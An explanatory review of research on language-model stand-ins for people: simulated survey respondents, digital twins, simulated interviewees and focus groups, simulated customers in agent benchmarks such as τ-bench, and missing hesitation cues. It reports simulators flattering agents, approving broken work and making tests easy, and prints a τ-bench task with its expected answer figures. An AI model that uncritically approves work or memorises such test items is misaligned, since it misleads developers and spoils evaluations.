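The company can still read the simulated shoppers' comments, which were more detailed than those from real participants. Real participants often wrote things like "It's good", while one simulated shopper called a product "kinda bougie". Comments like this can suggest questions to ask customers, but they aren't evidence that any customer has that objection.

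### What the 90% means

According to Maier and colleagues, the method achieves 90% of human test–retest reliability. The researchers calculated each product's average rating and found that the simulated and human averages correlated at about 0.72. When they randomly split each human panel in half, the two halves' averages correlated at about 0.80. The 90% is 0.72 divided by 0.80, not the share of simulated answers that were right.

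Nobody took the same survey twice, so the figure doesn't show whether individuals would repeat their answers. It can also exceed 100%, because each half-panel's averages include some sampling error. A simulation that reproduced the true averages exactly would have a correlation of √0.80 = 0.89 with a half-panel's averages and score 112%.

Direct ratings had already scored about 80%, because the occasional 2s and 4s tended to go to the right products. When the researchers gave GPT-4o a written description instead of a picture, direct ratings scored 90% and the new method 83%. The new method reliably produces a more realistic spread of answers, but its advantage in ranking products is less certain.

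Checking only whether the spread of answers is realistic can also lead a company to choose a version of a model that ranks products worse. When the researchers removed the personas from another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, its distribution of answers became more like the human one, but its score for ranking products fell from 92% to 50%, even with the best set of reference statements.

The researchers compared simulated intentions with stated intentions, not with sales, so these figures don't show how accurately the method predicts purchases. People gave nearly every product an average of about 4, probably partly out of politeness. The researchers also adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the method may do worse on others. They suspect that it works for oral care because the models' training data includes so many online discussions of it, which wouldn't help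 with an unfamiliar product.

### How closely a twin resembles its person

A digital twin is supposed to answer like one particular person, whereas ranking products requires only averages. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins of people who had already answered more than 500 questions. They ran 19 new studies on 1,784 of these people and their twins, measuring 164 outcomes such as whether the person would share an article or apply for a job.

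The average correlation between people's answers and their digital twins' was only 0.20. The researchers also scored how close the answers were, from 0 (opposite ends of the scale) to 1 (identical).

| What the model knew about the person | Closeness | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

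The extra answers improved the correlation but hardly brought the predictions closer to people's actual answers. Peng and colleagues explain this with an example of two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Personas with only demographics might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the twins put the two people in the right order. Twins could therefore give a company some help in deciding which customers to approach first, but not in predicting what each one will say.

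The twins' average answer to a question differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues point out that you would get a similar error by surveying roughly ten people.

They describe five distortions:

1. **Insufficient individuation:** The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own answers.
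2. **Stereotyping:** The twins' answers were closer still to those of personas with only demographics.
3. **Representation bias:** Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
4. **Ideological bias:** Twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and were more accepting of hiring by algorithm.
5. **Hyper-rationality:** Twins knew too many right answers. They also failed to show the compromise effect, in which people favour an option because it falls between two extremes.

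The last of these is a particular problem for pricing. A shop may stock an expensive coffee machine partly to make the mid-priced one look reasonable, and a test on twins could miss this effect. Twins did strongly prefer the default option in a famous experiment, but not in a new one, which suggests they were partly reproducing published findings.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) got better results in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer spoke with each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours about their lives and opinions. In the latest version of the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used the interviews to predict their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. The participants answered the questions twice, two weeks apart.

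| Basis for the prediction | Matched the person's answer |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 gives a relative accuracy of 92%, which is less impressive than it sounds because giving everyone the most common answer scores 75% by the same calculation. A more informative result is that the interview and survey answers together closed about 65% of the gap between demographics and people's own consistency.

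These twins were also more specific to the people they modeled. They agreed with their own person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. Simulations given only demographics had agreed more with the generic simulation than with their own person.

In five experiments, the digital twins typically predicted effects about five times their actual size, so a company testing new packaging on twins might expect far too large an improvement. In games with real money, the twins predicted people's choices no better than the average choice did, and the interviews didn't improve their predictions. Purchases also involve real money, so twins that predict attitudes well may not predict purchases well.

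Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from the questions they asked. Park and colleagues estimate that the interviews stated the answer to about one in ten survey questions and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues tested twins on a wide range of tasks, many of them new. Better models may have helped too, but when Peng and colleagues tried several others, including Gemini 3 Pro, no version had a correlation above 0.23. Verasight also found that adding information about each person didn't consistently improve its predictions.

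### Learning someone's writing style

Participants can also show their preferences through what they do. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) had GPT-4o summarise Wikipedia articles. Participants then edited the summaries to suit either young children watching television or busy managers. If an algorithm learns what a participant wants, later summaries should need fewer edits.

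The researchers tested two such algorithms. One gave GPT-4o the participant's previous edits as examples, and the other kept a written list of preferences inferred from those edits. They compared both with a version that did not learn from the edits.

With simulated participants, both algorithms beat the comparison version after a single edited summary, then stopped improving. With 30 real people, the algorithm that used examples showed no significant improvement. The one that kept a list did improve, but only eight people used it, and they seemed to be just cutting sentences. Gröner and Chiou concluded that neither algorithm had helped, whereas a software team relying on the simulation would have concluded that both had.

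The simulated participants were too easy to learn from because they rewrote summaries thoroughly and in a consistent style. Their versions for children averaged 157 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 88 for the versions people wrote. GPT-4o also both wrote the original summaries and played the participant who edited them, and its ordinary summaries already suited the preferences it simulated for a chief executive.

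People's edits contained less information, since someone might delete a sentence because they find it dull, think the summary is too long, or want to finish the task.

The human results are weak evidence, partly because the researchers excluded 34 of the 64 people who finished. They removed 18 for finishing in under five minutes and 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged. Some of those 16 may have been careless, but others may have preferred the summary as it was. The researchers report that looser exclusions didn't change their conclusions much.

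### Interviews and focus groups

In qualitative research, how people talk about a subject is often the main finding. For *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) asked 19 qualitative researchers to repeat an interview from one of their own projects with GPT-4 as the participant. Many were surprised at first by how familiar the answers sounded. One had studied older adults, and GPT-4's answers included a complaint the real participants had made, about a lack of control over daily life in care homes.

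After several more questions, the researchers became more critical. They raised six objections:

- The answers lacked concrete people, places and events.
- It was unclear whose knowledge or experience the answers expressed.
- The researcher had too much influence, because they wrote the persona and could keep changing it.
- The people being imitated hadn't consented and couldn't refuse to answer.
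- The views of some communities could disappear.
- Simulations could make real qualitative research seem unnecessary.

The simulated answers averaged 357 words, but one researcher complained that they had "detail without depth". Real ride-share drivers went off on tangents that were often useful, such as a story about a car breaking down on a Saturday evening. Another researcher found that people seldom described their daily routines and access needs straight away, and only worked them out as the interview went on. GPT-4 tended to give a neat list of concerns immediately.

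These researchers knew they were talking to a model and had reason to defend their profession. A newer model might well produce a story about a broken-down car. But no car broke down, so a ride-share company couldn't use the story to learn what happens to its drivers.

In focus groups, participants also influence each other. *Focus Agent* (2024) describes a simulated one in which an AI moderator plans the stages of a discussion and guides AI participants through them. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that simulated participants repeat themselves and soon run out of new ideas. Models can also drift from their assigned personas and agree too readily, so the group may reach a consensus that real voters wouldn't. The models' language tends to be too polished, without the hedges, fillers and interruptions of ordinary conversation.

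Novelli and colleagues advise political parties to consider what a focus group is for before simulating one. If a party has thirty possible slogans, simulated voters can help narrow them down, as long as real people test the best ones before the party pays for advertising. If it wants to know how voters come to see an issue as they discuss it, it needs a real group, even when the stakes are low. They also warn that party factions could rerun a simulation until they get the result they want. Their advice is based on a review of other research, and they haven't tested whether parties that follow it make better decisions.

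Some experimental evidence supports using simulated groups to produce ideas. In *Plurals* (2024), ten simulated conservatives described what they would want from a solar panel company, and a moderator model turned their comments into a proposal. In 88% of cases, real conservatives preferred such proposals to ones from a model without the simulated group. Because real people judged the proposals, the result doesn't depend on how realistic the simulated discussion was.

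Simulated participants can also help researchers improve their questions. In *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026) have 50 of them reason through a draft survey and look for different interpretations. One survey asked how much people trusted scientists. A scientist would be rating their own group, while someone who thinks science has become politicised would treat it as a question about politics, and both could choose the same number. Once the researcher has noticed the ambiguity, it doesn't matter whether the personas were accurate.

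### Preferences formed before and during the question

Someone who has bought the same toothpaste for ten years has a preference before anyone asks. A model given their shopping history might predict it well, and an interviewer would learn little from how they phrased the answer.

One of Park and colleagues' tests supports this. They replaced the interview transcripts with bullet points that kept the facts but removed the person's own phrasing. Accuracy on the General Social Survey fell from 69.4% to 68.7%. Deleting a random 80% of the transcript reduced accuracy to 67.1%. The wording therefore adds little to predictions of which option people choose, but the test didn't measure whether the wording helps predict how firmly they hold their opinions.

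Maier and colleagues made up a body wash with "mood-coded fragrance capsules" to illustrate the product ideas in their surveys. Very few people have an opinion about such a product. Suppose a woman picks 2 on the questionnaire after reading the description and saying, "Yeah, I'd buy that. Well, no, actually, my son has eczema, so I'd have to check what's in it."

A twin could correctly predict the 2, but the company would miss the most useful part of her answer. She liked the idea until she remembered her son, and clearer information about the ingredients might change her mind again. A twin could also write the same sentence, and the company would be right to look into eczema. But the company wouldn't know that this customer had the problem, or that it had changed her mind.

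Reactions like hers may be difficult to predict by any method. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on all the background information and up to 650 people's answers to the same question the digital twins were asked. The correlation between its predictions and other people's answers stayed below 0.29. Some of the remaining variation may depend on facts that the 500 questions didn't cover, such as a child's eczema, or on what happened to come to mind as people answered.

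As with political opinions, asking people again a few weeks later helps distinguish the two kinds of preference. If they give the same answers, the twin is predicting something reasonably stable, and the company can check its predictions against a sample of those answers. If many people have changed their minds, the company should ask them why.

A second interview also provides a better test of the twin. In Park and colleagues' study, people changed about one in five of their answers within two weeks. A twin that matches an answer the person has since changed is little use to a company whose product goes on sale next month.

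## Simulated users in tests of AI agents

A bad simulated answer in a survey spoils one entry in the data, but in a conversation it can also change everything that follows. This matters for testing AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as issuing a refund or changing a flight. Developers often test agents on simulated customers, and a customer who explains everything clearly makes the test easier.

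### How τ-bench works

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a widely used set of such tests, with 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. Each test runs like this:

1. A language model receives instructions for playing a customer. The agent can't see them.
2. The agent receives the company's policy and a set of tools, which are small programs that look up or change records in the company's database.
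3. The customer and the agent exchange messages until the customer ends the conversation. The agent can use its tools at any point.
4. A program compares the database with the one correct result and searches the agent's messages for any figures the customer needed. The agent passes only if both are right.

In one task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants the one that saves her more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. The agent passes if it refunds the bottle to her credit card, changes nothing else, and mentions 54.04 and 41.64.

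Yao and colleagues rewrote the instructions until each task had only one possible outcome. This allows automatic marking, but it excludes customers who haven't made up their minds. For example, the benchmark couldn't include someone who wants an exchange until she hears the price.

τ-bench also measures consistency. If an agent succeeds in c of n trials of a task, the estimated chance that it would succeed in k trials out of k is:

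pass^k = (ways to choose k of the c successes) / (ways to choose k of the n trials)

An agent that succeeds in six of eight trials of a task has a pass^1 of 75%. Its pass^2, the chance that two of those trials picked at random both succeeded, is 15/28, or about 54%. In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%.

The trials differ only because both models' wording is partly random. Eight trials with a simulated Mei are more like eight calls from one customer than calls from eight people with the same problem.

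Newer benchmarks have kept the basic design. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor, τ²-bench, in which the customer can also use tools, as in technical support. In *T1-Bench* (2026), simulated customers search, book and cancel across several services. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) adds emotional behaviour. Its comparison table marks this as absent from τ-bench, although τ-bench's instructions for Mei describe her as "in debt and sad today".

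### Why the customer's manner matters

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues gave τ-bench's tasks to real people and printed some of the conversations beside simulated ones. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, ZIP code and order number, the person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". The agent couldn't find the account, so the person tried a user ID. When the agent asked which order it was, the person typed "I am not sure". The conversation took eight turns.

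GPT-4o needed three turns in the same role. It gave the name and ZIP code in a full sentence, wrote that it didn't remember the order number, and later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message.

Every extra turn gives the agent another chance to pick the wrong order or forget something. The person's version also tests whether the agent can work out what information is missing and ask for it, and an agent that is bad at this could still do well with the customer GPT-4o plays.

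A cooperative customer can also hurt the agent's score. In an airline task, the agent found a reservation for the wrong trip. The person playing the customer just repeated "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, in the same role, apologised for not knowing the right number, then told the agent to add three bags to the reservation it had found. If a customer approves a change to the wrong booking, the final database will be wrong.

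Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, found even stronger signs of excessive cooperation outside customer service. They compared 2,124 conversations by 146 people with 1,856 simulated ones. The users asked an assistant for help with trips, recipes, gifts or learning a skill.

| | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Gave only positive feedback | 99.6% | 25.1% |
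| Gave no feedback | 0.3% | 71.7% |
| Promised to follow the advice | 95.6% | 13.6% |
| Polite in tone | 99.8% | 4.7% |
| Tokens per turn | 178 | 37 |

The people used a wider range of assistants and tasks, which may explain some of the difference but can hardly explain a gap between 5% and 99.8%. Most people moved on to their next question without saying whether the last answer had helped. An agent tested only on simulated users would get little practice at noticing when someone is dissatisfied.

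### Putting people in the simulator's place

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 Americans to play the customer in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three people per task. They then had 31 models play the same customers, keeping GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

For each habit, such as hedging, they compared the simulator's rate M with the people's rate H:

overlap = 100 × 2·min(M, H) / (M + H)

People hedged in 7.3% of their turns and GPT-4o in 14.6%, so the overlap is 100 × (2 × 7.3)/(7.3 + 14.6), or 67. UserLM-8B, a small model trained to write users' messages, hedged in 3.0% and scores 58. The formula compares only overall rates, so a simulator that added "maybe" to a random 7.3% of its turns would score 100, even though the agent could learn nothing from those hedges about what the customer was unsure of.

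The researchers averaged the overlaps within each of four groups of habits, then averaged those four scores with two other measures to get the overall index. The table compares the scores of the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, with human scores, which the researchers got by comparing separate groups of participants with each other.

| Part of the index | What it compares | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
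|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, repetition | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information pattern | How much the customer reveals, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | Hedges, certainty, questions, objections | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusations, changes of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Task outcomes | How often the agent succeeds, by difficulty | 91.9 | 88.1 |
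| Evaluation | Ratings of the agent afterwards | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Overall | | 92.7 | 76.0 |

Communication style accounts for about 7 points of the 17-point difference between them. Other simulators had similar problems. Only 1% of GPT-4o's turns had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's turns, and 49% of its turns contained a polite expression, compared with 15% of people's.

Simulators also tended to reveal more at the start. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini used 43% of its words in its first two turns, while people used 32% of theirs. Questions such as "What do you mean?" made up only 0.8% of people's turns and none of GPT-5-mini's.

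When things went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while simulators often suggested an alternative. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of turns, compared with 8.4% for people. But the researchers counted phrases signalling such a change across all turns, not only those that followed a mistake by the agent, so these figures don't show how either group responds to errors.

Counting hedging words can overstate doubt in simulated users, as it can in people, because some of those words are only a manner of speaking. In a task about exchanging a luggage set, one participant began "Um, hi" and asked whether the exchange was possible. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wondered whether "maybe" it was cursed with bad luck. The word "maybe" counts as a hedge, but here it expresses no uncertainty about the luggage.

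### Does an easier customer raise the score?

The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators than with people, and Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that simulated customers put agents in an "easy mode".

This is plausible, but the index doesn't show that manner alone explains the difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched people's task outcomes as closely as the groups of people matched each other, but scored only 26.4 for communication style. A simulator can apparently produce realistic success rates while sounding very unlike a customer.

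The researchers also tried to make GPT-5-mini more realistic by telling it to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. Its politeness fell from 44% of turns to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But it hedged in 13% of turns, up from 7%, while people hedged in 6%. The error in its task outcomes grew from 0.18 to 0.29, and its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The experiment was small and used one prompt, but it suggests that telling a model to sound less certain can easily make it hedge too much.

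The human results have limitations too. Participants were pretending to want a refund, and someone who misreads a task sheet makes errors that a real customer wouldn't. But the researchers also used a model to remove conversations in which people played the role badly. In a check against 51 conversations the researchers had judged themselves, the model rejected 6 of the 40 good ones, so the remaining participants may have been unusually careful.

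People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench's automatic check marked as failures. Some of these may have been acceptable solutions that the benchmark didn't allow for. But customers can't see the database, so others may have left happy without knowing, for example, that their refund had gone to the wrong card. A company would want to know about both kinds of case, and neither people's judgments nor the automatic check can replace the other.

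### Different customers, different errors

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked in *Lost in Simulation* whether simulated customers represent some people better than others. They first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model simulating the customer. The agent's success rate on the shop tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched simulators between two versions of an agent could mistake that difference of about 9 points for an improvement in the agent.

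They then chose 18 tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels, and gave them to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. A task's difficulty was the share of five simulated trials in which the agent succeeded, from 0% to 100%. To measure how well the simulator predicted success with people, they took the gap at each level and averaged the gaps:

calibration error = sum of (share of conversations at the level × |success with people − success with simulator|)

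| Group | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| US, Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, African American English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

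The agent succeeded in 50% of the simulated conversations on these tasks, almost exactly its rate with speakers of Standard American English. But the overall rates matched because the simulator's overestimates at some levels cancelled out its underestimates at others, and its average error per level was 11.7 points. A developer who compared only the overall rates would think the simulation was nearly perfect for this group.

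Some of this error comes from how the researchers chose the levels. If a task has a true success rate of 20%, the agent will fail all five trials about a third of the time (0.8⁵). The task then goes into the 0% level, where people can only match or exceed the simulated rate. The 30.8% success rate of US participants at that level therefore partly reflects chance in the simulated trials. This can't explain the difference between groups, since everyone had tasks from the same set.

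Success rates differed statistically significantly between the two American dialect groups, and the gap was widest among people over 55, at 52.1% and 33.4%. The study recruited only White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American English, so it can't separate dialect from other differences between the groups. Success rates did not differ significantly between countries, although the simulator's predictions were less accurate for Indian participants than for young speakers of Standard American English.

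Simulated customers again used polite expressions more often than people did, in 39.2% of turns compared with 19.9%, and they asked questions roughly twice as often. But their messages weren't much longer than people's, so not all simulators are wordy.

Telling the simulator to be less polite reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American English and 6.2 for Indians, but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator an Indian name and home city helped predict the agent's success with Indians, but giving it a Kenyan name and home city made the predictions 8.6 points worse.

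Simulated customers can also mislead developers about what to fix. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures and the customer alone for 40%. In the conversations with people, the shares were 24% and 62%. A team that studies simulated failures may therefore correct the agent's actions when it would help more to have the agent check that it has understood the request. Some participants may have misread their instructions, though, which would exaggerate the share of customer errors.

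### Checking the checks

In November, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested existing methods for finding bad user simulators by deliberately introducing ten faults into simulated users. They worked from real sessions in which people had asked agents to build things such as apps and games. The faults included a changed goal, a missing requirement, favouritism towards one agent and a willingness to approve broken work.

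Three earlier sets of measures each detected only five or six of the ten faults, and none detected the favouritism. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but they had designed both the faults and the measures, so the result doesn't show how well the measures would detect faults that nobody had thought of.

One fault the researchers introduced was to cut the simulated users' conversations short. This made the length of the conversations more realistic, because the undamaged simulator tended to keep talking longer than people did. The new measures of overall behaviour did not detect the fault, and only a check on whether each simulated user had kept to their requirements detected it.

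The undamaged simulators also had problems. One simulated user asked two agents for a YouTube channel package with a logo and a banner. The first agent made image files, while the second only wrote prompts for the user to paste into another program. The simulated user called both results "perfect", which gives a developer no reason to prefer the first agent.

Another simulated user was too helpful in a different way. The real person had complained that an app wasn't updating, but the simulated one identified a mistake in the code and explained how to fix it. An agent that can't find its own bugs would look much better when tested with this user.

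Hathidara, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MIRRORBENCH*, measured whether simulated users sound human, but not whether the agent succeeds. They gave six models a summary of the user's goal and manner in each of 795 real conversations, and had the models write new messages for that user. The assistant followed the course of the original conversation. This makes the messages easier to compare, but it also means that an odd request from a simulated user can't divert the assistant.

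A judge model then compared the simulated messages with the real ones. When Claude 4 Sonnet was the judge, it rated Gemini 2.5 Pro and itself as the most human-like. GPT-4o's similarity to real users ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on which model judged it. Human annotators broadly agreed with Claude's judgements, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.70 on the similarity scores.

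A simulated user can also sound more human while acting less like the particular person it stands in for. On one dataset, Hathidara and colleagues gave Claude only a short topic instead of the full summary. The judge picked the simulated user as the more human of the two 84% of the time, up from 62%, but its similarity to the real user fell from 0.213 to 0.189 because it drifted from what that person had wanted.

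### Stronger models and specially trained ones

A stronger model doesn't reliably make a better simulated user. In Zhou, Sun and colleagues' index, newer GPT models generally did better than GPT-3.5-turbo, but the much more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, below Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 66.0. Developers train these models to be helpful assistants that give complete, polite answers, and this training may prepare them poorly to play an impatient customer.

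Training a model on the user's side of conversations is an obvious remedy, but the results so far are mixed. The four specially trained models in the index scored between 46.9 and 67.2. UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent instead of playing the user. The agent being tested also succeeded less often with these models than with people, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty in following the task instructions. In the November study, a trained simulator called MIMESIS-9B came last of six.

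The results on MirrorBench are more favourable. USP, a small model trained specifically to simulate users, sounded more human than several much larger general-purpose models on two of the three judged measures across all four datasets. The task probably explains some of the difference from τ-bench. USP had to write a few plausible messages in a conversation whose course was already fixed, while a simulated τ-bench customer has to remember several conditions and respond to whatever the agent does.

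Most of the trained models in these comparisons were also small, with roughly seven to nine billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Their poor results may reflect their size more than their training. A fair test would give a leading model the same training, which none of these studies did.

### The case for simulated users

Simulators make tests easier to repeat and cheaper to run. A developer can give 18 agents exactly the same customers, fix a problem, and rerun the whole test that afternoon. In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a simulated maths-tutoring conversation cost about 9 cents, compared with $5.33 for one with a person.

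The researchers collected 909 conversations in which people used nine assistants for maths tutoring or writing documents, then rated the assistants. GPT-4o played the same users and also rated the assistants. The researchers grouped the conversations by assistant and by difficulty or document type, and checked whether the simulated and human ratings ranked the 27 groups in the same order. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings.

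With a basic prompt, the correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the model received a profile of each user, with details such as message length, how often they asked for clarification and what they already knew. In tutoring, the profile also reduced the average message from 90 words to 24, compared with 16 for people.

When GPT-4o rated real people's tutoring conversations, its ratings had a correlation of 0.83 with theirs. When simulated users also replaced the people, the correlation fell to 0.77, so this made the ranking only a little worse. The loss was larger for documents, where the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.70.

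Dou and colleagues also found that writing style alone had little effect on how well the ratings agreed, but that habits such as asking for clarification mattered more in tutoring. Some of the differences measured by Zhou, Sun and colleagues' index, such as politeness, may therefore matter less to a developer than the overall score implies.

These profiles came from the conversations the model was imitating. A company could write similar profiles from a year of chat logs, but it would have no logs for a new service. For documents, people also gave all but two weak assistants similar ratings, so part of that correlation may come from spotting those two.

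### Choosing an agent and predicting its service

In the November study, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues ranked nine agents using each of six simulators and compared the results with a ranking based on real users' reactions. SimulatorArena's method came closest, with a Kendall correlation of 0.67. Nine agents form 36 pairs, so if there were no ties, the simulator put 30 pairs in the right order and 6 in the wrong one. The researchers' own best simulator scored 0.44, or 26 right and 10 wrong, even though it behaved more like real users in other respects.

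A simulator can rank agents correctly and still score them all too high, for example by adding ten points to each score. That error wouldn't affect a developer's choice between agents, but it would mislead a company planning its service. An airline that expected a success rate of 77.8% would plan for about 22 failures in every 100 requests. If the actual rate were 63.6%, it would have about 36 and need more staff to handle them.

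The ranking goes wrong when the simulator's behavior suits some agents better than others. Suppose agent A completes 80% of fully detailed requests and, because it asks good questions, 70% of vague ones. Agent B completes 85% of the detailed requests and 50% of the vague ones.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers, 90% of requests complete | 79% | 81.5% |
| Real customers, 30% of requests complete | 73% | 60.5% |

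B does better in the simulation, although A would serve real customers much better. None of the studies that gave τ-bench tasks to people can show how often this happens, because the people in each study dealt with only one agent. Their results cast doubt on the benchmark's success rates, but they don't show that it ranks agents in the wrong order.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest using simulators to compare many agents and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. The human check can detect only fairly large differences. If two agents each have 165 separate conversations with people and succeed in about 65% of them, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 10 points. With 16,500 simulated conversations each, it would be about 1 point, but that margin accounts only for chance. Running more simulations won't correct the result if simulated customers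 give away their order numbers too readily.

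## Model-written hesitation and uncertainty

A developer can add "uh" and "I think" to a simulated customer's messages, but it is difficult to get a language model to hesitate about as often as people do and over the same answers.

### Why models leave the cues out

Language models learn mainly from writing, and writers delete their hesitations. Tufts Now's *Researchers discover why AI does a poor job of knowing when to chime in on a conversation* (2024) describes an experiment in which a model was much worse than people at spotting the points in a transcript where another speaker could take over. The researchers blamed a lack of transcribed talk in its training data. But *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?* (Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter, 2025) cites work in which models with extra training on conversation still failed at this task, so more data may not be enough.

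Transcripts can also lose their fillers before a model is trained on them. Wang, Lao and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Representation of Backchannels and Fillers in Fine-tuned Language Models*, note that researchers often delete "uh" and "uh-huh" as noise, partly because this helps software analyse the grammar more accurately. They also observed that Llama-3 8B, a small model from Meta, barely produced either sound without further training. This is consistent with fillers having been removed from its training data, though it doesn't show what Meta removed.

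After this first stage, developers tune models on people's judgments of which of two replies is better. Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, examined two collections of such judgments and found that they favoured positive and repetitive replies. These measurements help explain why simulated chats are so agreeable, but they don't cover fillers. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, argue that tuning for helpfulness also makes models overconfident. They cite a test in which ChatGPT misidentified news articles 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. The test shows overconfidence but doesn't establish that tuning caused it.

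The last explanation is that a model doesn't have the difficulties that make people hesitate. A person says "uh" while searching for a word, but a model has no listener waiting and can't run out of breath. Mayor and colleagues argue similarly that people keep their turns short because planning speech is hard work. The explanation is conjecture, and it can't be complete. Novelists write convincing stammers without stammering, so a model could in principle copy hesitation it doesn't have.

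### Simulated telephone calls

Mayor and colleagues compared 200 real calls with six sets of about 200 generated calls each. The real calls came from Switchboard, a collection of American telephone conversations in which strangers discussed an assigned topic. Each generated call matched a real one in topic and in the speakers' age, sex and education.

The researchers counted "oh", which often shows that the speaker has just learned something, and "uh-huh", a backchannel (a sound listeners make to show they are following). In some sets, they told the model to use these words.

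| | Words per turn | "Oh" per 100 words | "Uh-huh" per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| GPT-4 | 53 | 0.16 | About 0 |
| GPT-4, told to use them | 56 | 1.19 | 0.12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 | 0.07 | About 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, told to use them | 78 | 0.68 | 0.14 |

Rates per 100 words understate how odd the instructed calls were, because the generated turns were so long. The people said "oh" roughly once every 13 turns, while GPT-4 said it about twice every three turns. Mayor and colleagues report that Claude began 77% of its turns with "oh", although the rate in the table implies a figure closer to half.

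In the real calls, "uh-huh" often stood alone while the other person kept talking, but in the generated calls it usually opened a long speech. Two smaller models, Vicuna and Wayfarer, wrote turns of a more natural length (17 and 19 words) but almost never used "uh-huh". They wrote each call all at once instead of turn by turn, so either the models or the method could explain their shorter turns.

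These counts exclude "uh" and "um", so they are only indirect evidence about hesitation. Agreement is more closely related to stance. With the basic instructions, GPT-4 opened 24% of its turns with "absolutely" and another 7.5% with "I couldn't agree more". In real calls, a late or lukewarm "yes" can reveal reluctance, and that signal is lost when a speaker agrees heartily with everything.

Readers did not always notice the difference between real and generated dialogue. When Mayor and colleagues showed people excerpts of at least 400 words and paid them for correct guesses, they judged 64% of the real excerpts and 29% of the generated ones to be human. With only four turns, the figures were 44% and 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Readers misjudged real openings especially often, attributing them to bots in 71% of judgments. Readers' judgments are therefore a poor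 test of whether a short piece of dialogue resembles real talk.

### Meetings without misunderstandings

In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors in Human Social Interaction*, Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) looked for such behaviour in longer conversations. Their test, CoCoEval, gives a model 30 turns from a real meeting or debate, plus a summary of what came before, and asks it to write the next 30. Another model, o4-mini, then checks both the generated turns and what the people really said for ten kinds of behaviour.

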